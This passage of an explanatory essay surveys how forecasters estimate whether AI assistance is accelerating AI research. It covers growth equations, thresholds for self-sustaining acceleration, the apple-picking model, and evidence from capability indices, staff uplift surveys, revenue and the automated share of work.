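Most forecasts start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. (He also worked on Bloom's study of research productivity. The weak-link model described earlier is by Benjamin Jones, a different economist.) Applied to AI, the equation describes software efficiency, *A*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define this as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a better training method reaches the same level with half the computing, *A* has doubled. Its growth rate is

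*g* = *c* × *R*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*),

where *R* is research input and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* sets how much extra research helps. Forecasters usually put it below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. With *a* = 0.5, doubling research input raises the speed of progress 2^0.5 = 1.41 times. The exponent *b* sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

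The feedback enters through *R*. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes *g* = *c* × *A*^(*a* − *b*), with a new constant. Progress then speeds up only if *a* is greater than *b*. The table shows how many months each doubling of software efficiency takes if *a* = 0.5 and the first takes a year.

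| Doubling | *b* = 0.25 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.1 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| Third | 8.5 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 7.1 | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |

The doubling times for *b* = 0.25 shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about six years and three months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capability goes to infinity in a finite time. No real system could do that. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives one reason, which is that the equation leaves out the generation time, or how long an AI system takes to help build its successor. Capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a model always takes at least three months, progress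 can still be faster than exponential, provided each generation improves by a larger factor than the one before, but capability stays finite at any given date.

Forecasters need only the ratio *a*/*b*, which economists call the return to research, and not *a* and *b* separately. When software efficiency grows at a constant rate, the gain from extra research exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so *a* times the growth rate of *R* equals *b* times the growth rate of *A*. The return is therefore the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. The threshold *a* > *b* means a return above 1.

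### Why uplift and progress come apart

Uplift raises only the labour part of *R*, which also includes the chips that run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of its models.

Suppose researchers' labour makes up a share *s* of research input, and a given percentage gain in labour always has the same effect. An uplift of *u* then multiplies *R* by *u*^*s*. If a company spends sensibly, *s* is roughly labour's share of research spending, because otherwise the company would gain by moving money from one input to the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. With *s* = 1/3, the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the autumn would multiply research input by 2.3 and,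 with *a* = 0.5, the speed of software progress by 1.5.

The effect would be smaller if labour and chips were poor substitutes for each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of a model in which the ease of substitution can vary. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's group, which calls their findings inconclusive.

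A constant uplift, even a large one, speeds up progress only temporarily, so a lasting acceleration needs an uplift that keeps growing. Suppose software efficiency and research input both triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and *a* and *b* are both 0.5. If AI permanently doubles research input, on top of its usual growth, software progress immediately runs 1.41 times as fast. But faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the speed falls to 1.20 times the old one after one year and 1.11 times after two. Software ends up twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and its growth returns to the old rate.

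### A threshold of 15% per index point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their formal work because people use it for anything from AI writing some code to AI building its successor unaided. They ask instead when AI would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, the amount of computing and other outside inputs stay fixed. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion. It can be met without full automation, and fully automated research can still fail to meet it because of diminishing returns.

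They represent AI development as quantities joined by arrows. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength. Their simplest model has a single loop, in which the current level of software affects how easy the next improvement is. The next model adds the loop that matters most for forecasts, in which better software makes AI models more capable, which in turn improve software faster.

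Other forecasting models add possible bottlenecks (human labour, data, and computing for training, experiments and running agents) and an economic loop, in which more capable AI earns revenue that buys more chips. Another model separates "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In that model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI progress, so AI research could accelerate without much change in the economy.

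For the main loop, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch's data, a tenfold rise in training compute has been associated with a gain of about 15 index points, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm. They assume better software has the same effect as more compute, so the last term is 6.5. They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year. One extra index point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

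Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. In February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the current model, studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which is what a 9% gain per point compounds to over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening.

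The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period, because it uses staff's own estimate and treats a gain in labour as a gain in all research effort. If the real gain was 1.6 times, as Greenblatt estimates, each index point added only about 3%, a fifth of what the threshold requires. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. Staff estimates went from about 4 times in March to about 12 times in the autumn. If the models improved by nine points in those seven months, close to the industry's usual pace, each point added about 13%. The 13% is rough because the two estimates came from different kinds of survey, and it would be lower if Anthropic's models improved faster than that.

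The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and the table shows the threshold each implies if research input still tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Where the estimate applies | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training at the largest scales | 0.8 | 18% |
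| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls to 7%, so feedback of 9% would exceed it. But research input may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input is growing much faster than before, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The finding that feedback is too weak therefore depends on two growth rates that the companies don't publish. In a note on the paper, METR researchers Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

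### Picking the low apples first

The feedback equation treats software efficiency as a single number, so an improvement that took a deep idea counts the same as one that took patience. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, keep the two apart. In their model, possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly, while an AI agent picks quickly but can reach only the lowest share, λ. The share of apples left on the tree is

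λ·e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ)·e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ),

where *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which they find unpicked apples. The left-hand term is the low apples, which both pick, and the right-hand term is the high ones, which only people pick.

Suppose an agent can reach half of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person does, so that *r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1 per million dollars.

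| Spending | Apples left, agents only | Apples left, people only |
|---|---|---|
| $2.2 million | 56% | 80% |
| $7 million | 50% | 50% |
| $20 million | 50% | 14% |

Agents make faster progress than people at first but then stall, and people overtake them at about $7 million of spending. Cunningham and Shetty suggest using this crossing point to measure an agent's ability, as the amount of human work it can match. For the agents of March 2026, they put it at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another, so the calibration is rough. Running the agent twice doesn't double the result, because the first run has already made the easiest gains.

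A company that wants the most apples for its money spends on agents until another dollar would achieve more if spent on people. In the example, this happens after ln 9 ≈ 2.2 million dollars. People alone would have needed $5.9 million to get that far, so an analyst who looked only at this period would report that progress per dollar was 2.7 times as fast as before. People then take over again and remove about a tenth of the remaining apples per million dollars, the same rate as before the agents arrived. The agents moved progress forward without changing its later rate, so a record of the early gains overstates the lasting acceleration.

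Experience with AI research problems fits the model fairly well. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped, for a total gain of about 11%. He called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In the nanoGPT competition, people contributed Muon, a new way to update a model during training, which cut training time by 21%, while two of the AI contributions cut it by around 1% each. The mathematician Terence Tao predicted that each big advance in the models would bring a few more solutions to the Erdős problems, and the burst of solutions in October 2026 looks like a much larger jump of this kind.

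Cunningham and Shetty also give conditions under which the jumps could feed on themselves. In this version, each generation of agents picks everything within its reach, and the next generation's reach grows by *k* for every extra unit picked. Progress without people then sustains itself only if

*f*(λ) × *k* > 1,

where *f*(λ) is how densely the apples grow just above the agents' present reach. If *k* is 1.2 and the density is 0.7, each gain in reach leads to a gain 0.84 times as large, and progress fizzles out. If the density is 1, each gain leads to one 1.2 times as large. An agent's progress on easy problems is therefore weak evidence about runaway growth, because what counts is how many improvements lie just beyond what it can do now.

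The model leaves out a lot, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge. It omits agents that help people work faster, and it assumes that nobody waits for computing. Companies also release new AI models so often that separate jumps could merge into a smooth rise. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025 covers several generations of agents, so it could reflect a series of jumps or a lasting change in the trend. A company could tell which by having one fixed agent work on the same research problem for several months. If the apple-picking model is right, the agent's gains should run out.

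### Watching outcomes

Forecasters disagree about which evidence to trust first. Some trust the trend in model capabilities, because they think AI help matters only if models improve faster. Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration on several measures around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on its index has since risen steadily, by about 14 to 16 points a year through September 2026. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

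The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 post, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. The lower end of his range is close to what Cunningham's threshold gives with Greenblatt's 1.6-fold gain, where the feedback would have to be about five times stronger. With the staff's fourfold estimate, less than a doubling would be enough. Much of the difference between the two assessments could therefore come from how much one trusts the staff's estimate. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

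The index can rise steadily even if AI is helping quite a lot, because growing computing budgets account for much of the rise. According to Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. The index gains 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so this growth adds 9 to 10 points a year. Software that becomes three times as efficient each year adds another 7. The total of 16 to 18 is slightly above the measured trend, so ordinary growth in computing and software is enough to explain the trend without any AI acceleration. If software progress became twice as fast, the index would rise only about 1.4 times as fast. Its growth would slow to about 7 points a year if companies ran short of money or electricity and stopped adding computing, even with software improving at the same rate as before.

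METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. By the same arithmetic, if Anthropic's mix of computing and software resembled the industry's, software would have to improve about three times as fast as before to raise the whole index 1.9 times as fast. AI alone seems unlikely to have had so large an effect, which is a reason to take seriously METR's own suggestion that some of the acceleration may be an artefact.

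Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind doubt METR's result. They objected that Anthropic had redacted too much and that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its capabilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer the second objection, since most research computing goes to experiments and, increasingly, to agents. Spending on running agents is also hard to classify as either more computing or more AI help.

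The published trend can also lag behind what companies have already built. According to The Indian Express, METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. Zvi argues that with public models alone, one could still see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Before those results, Todd had described Mythos as on trend on one version of the index and as six months of progress in two months on another. A reader pointed out that both versions used the same Anthropic scores, which someone had converted to Epoch's scale for the first comparison. Todd adds that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

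### How secrecy hides software gains

Nobody outside AI companies can observe software efficiency directly, so researchers estimate it as the part of a model's improvement that extra training compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate productivity. Companies have released little about the training compute of their models since 2024, so outsiders can no longer make this estimate reliably. The capability index can also miss gains in efficiency. If a company found a much better training method and used it to train its next model more cheaply instead of making it more capable, the index wouldn't move.

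The subtraction can mislead even when the data are good, because some software improvements help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. Suppose *A* is 8 and *T* is 4, so capability is 16. If the company doubles its training compute and changes nothing else, capability rises to 64. An outsider who divides capability by compute sees software efficiency rise from 4 to 8, although nobody has improved the software. Doubling *A* to 16 at the original scale would not have raised capability.

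Todd watches two signals that companies can't easily keep secret. One is revenue, since customers have little reason to pay for benchmark scores. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracks, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times, so as Anthropic's share of the total increases, total growth rises towards its rate even if neither company speeds up.

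His other signal is the price of renting chips, which had fallen by about 30% a year and then rose by 30% in four months. If AI systems could do the work of skilled people, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run them. But a shortage of chips, or heavy demand for coding agents that don't speed up AI research, would also raise the price. Neither signal can distinguish the effects of better software from those of larger budgets.

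### Watching uplift

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, places more weight on uplift. The main argument for this is that if the feedback loop is starting, uplift should rise before the capability trend bends. Researchers work faster as soon as they get a better assistant, but the models they build with it appear months later.

According to Todd, the group's estimate of the real uplift in the spring was close to Greenblatt's 1.6 times, and its default model put the takeoff about two years later. The date depends on assumptions about how strongly progress speeds up further progress, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median values gave two years. Todd says the takeoff could come much sooner if the staff who reported a fourfold gain were right.

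A constant bias in the staff surveys would matter little for a leading signal, which depends on how fast uplift grows. But that growth may also be hard to interpret. Todd noted that a rise in uplift from 2 times to 4 times between two models released months apart equalled about 16-fold growth a year. The later rise from 4 to 12 corresponds to six- or sevenfold growth a year. If uplift did grow sixfold a year and labour made up a third of research input, AI would make research input grow fast enough to speed up software progress by about 1.5 times while this continued.

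Forecasters can also discount the surveys too much. According to Zvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. These forecasters discounted too much if METR is right that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but they may have been about right if Anthropic's earlier benchmark scores were too low, which METR thinks possible.

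Uplift is also a poor measure of what agents do on their own. The Indian Express reports METR's view that most of the AI contribution so far came from people using models as research assistants, but that there were signs autonomous work would soon matter more. A researcher who hands a whole project to an agent may not be able to say how much faster she works, because she is no longer doing the work herself.

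### Watching the share of work automated

The automated share enters the feedback equation more directly than uplift does. Suppose AI contributes a share *s* of research input, people and chips contribute the rest, and only the AI part grows as software improves. Then *R* grows in proportion to *A*^*s*, and progress sustains its own acceleration if *s* × *a* > *b*, which means *s* must exceed 1 divided by the return to research. With a return of 1, even complete automation wouldn't be enough. With a return of 2.1, *s* would have to exceed 48%. If experiments on scarce chips make up half of research input, *s* can't go above 50% even if AI replaces every researcher.

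Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate a far lower threshold in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which models the whole economy. AI in this model also helps to design chips and produce the income that pays for them, and automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in ordinary production, because hardware research has had weaker diminishing returns.

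The 26% of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led in August can't be compared directly with the 13% threshold, because the threshold refers to tasks throughout the economy and leading a task under supervision is less than automating it. The threshold also assumes that tasks only people can do never hold back output. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, though they show that automating new tasks quickly enough could offset them. Close to the threshold, explosive growth might take many decades to become extreme.

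Their model also suggests that the share of tasks automated gives little warning of explosive growth. In the model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive, so an error of a few points in measuring the share could hide which case applies. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR made a related objection, that large acceleration could come before AI research is fully automated. A company that watches only for full automation could therefore miss the acceleration.

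### Matching the measure to the question

The three positions are partly answers to different questions, and a forecast should use the measure that fits its question.

| Forecasting question | Most suitable measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are AI models improving faster than before? | Capability index that includes unreleased models | Growth in training compute, to subtract its effect |
| How much of the speed-up is due to AI? | Progress multiplier | An estimate of the pace without AI |
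| Will progress speed up in the next year or so? | Growth of uplift with each new model | Timed tasks as well as surveys, and labour's share of research input |
| Could the acceleration continue without more chips or staff? | Research effort gained per index point, against the threshold | Companies' figures for software efficiency and research spending |
| Did a new agent cause a jump or a lasting change? | Gains by one fixed agent over several months | A fixed problem and budget |
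| Will the rest of the economy speed up? | Revenue, use and performance on tasks that are hard to score | Evidence from outside software and mathematics |

Some published forecasts can be matched to the table. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a capability index can test that forecast. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. A capability index can't test that prediction, because one would need to see which parts of the work agents can complete without people.

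Regulators and investors may care most about the progress multiplier, because some commitments depend on it. According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic disclosed before its planned stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Judging whether it has done so requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. Answering the question about sustained acceleration also requires data that outsiders lack, including how research spending is divided between salaries, experiments and running agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on running agents.

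The most informative test would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI agents in place of extra staff, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, a company's uplift could keep rising without its models improving much faster.
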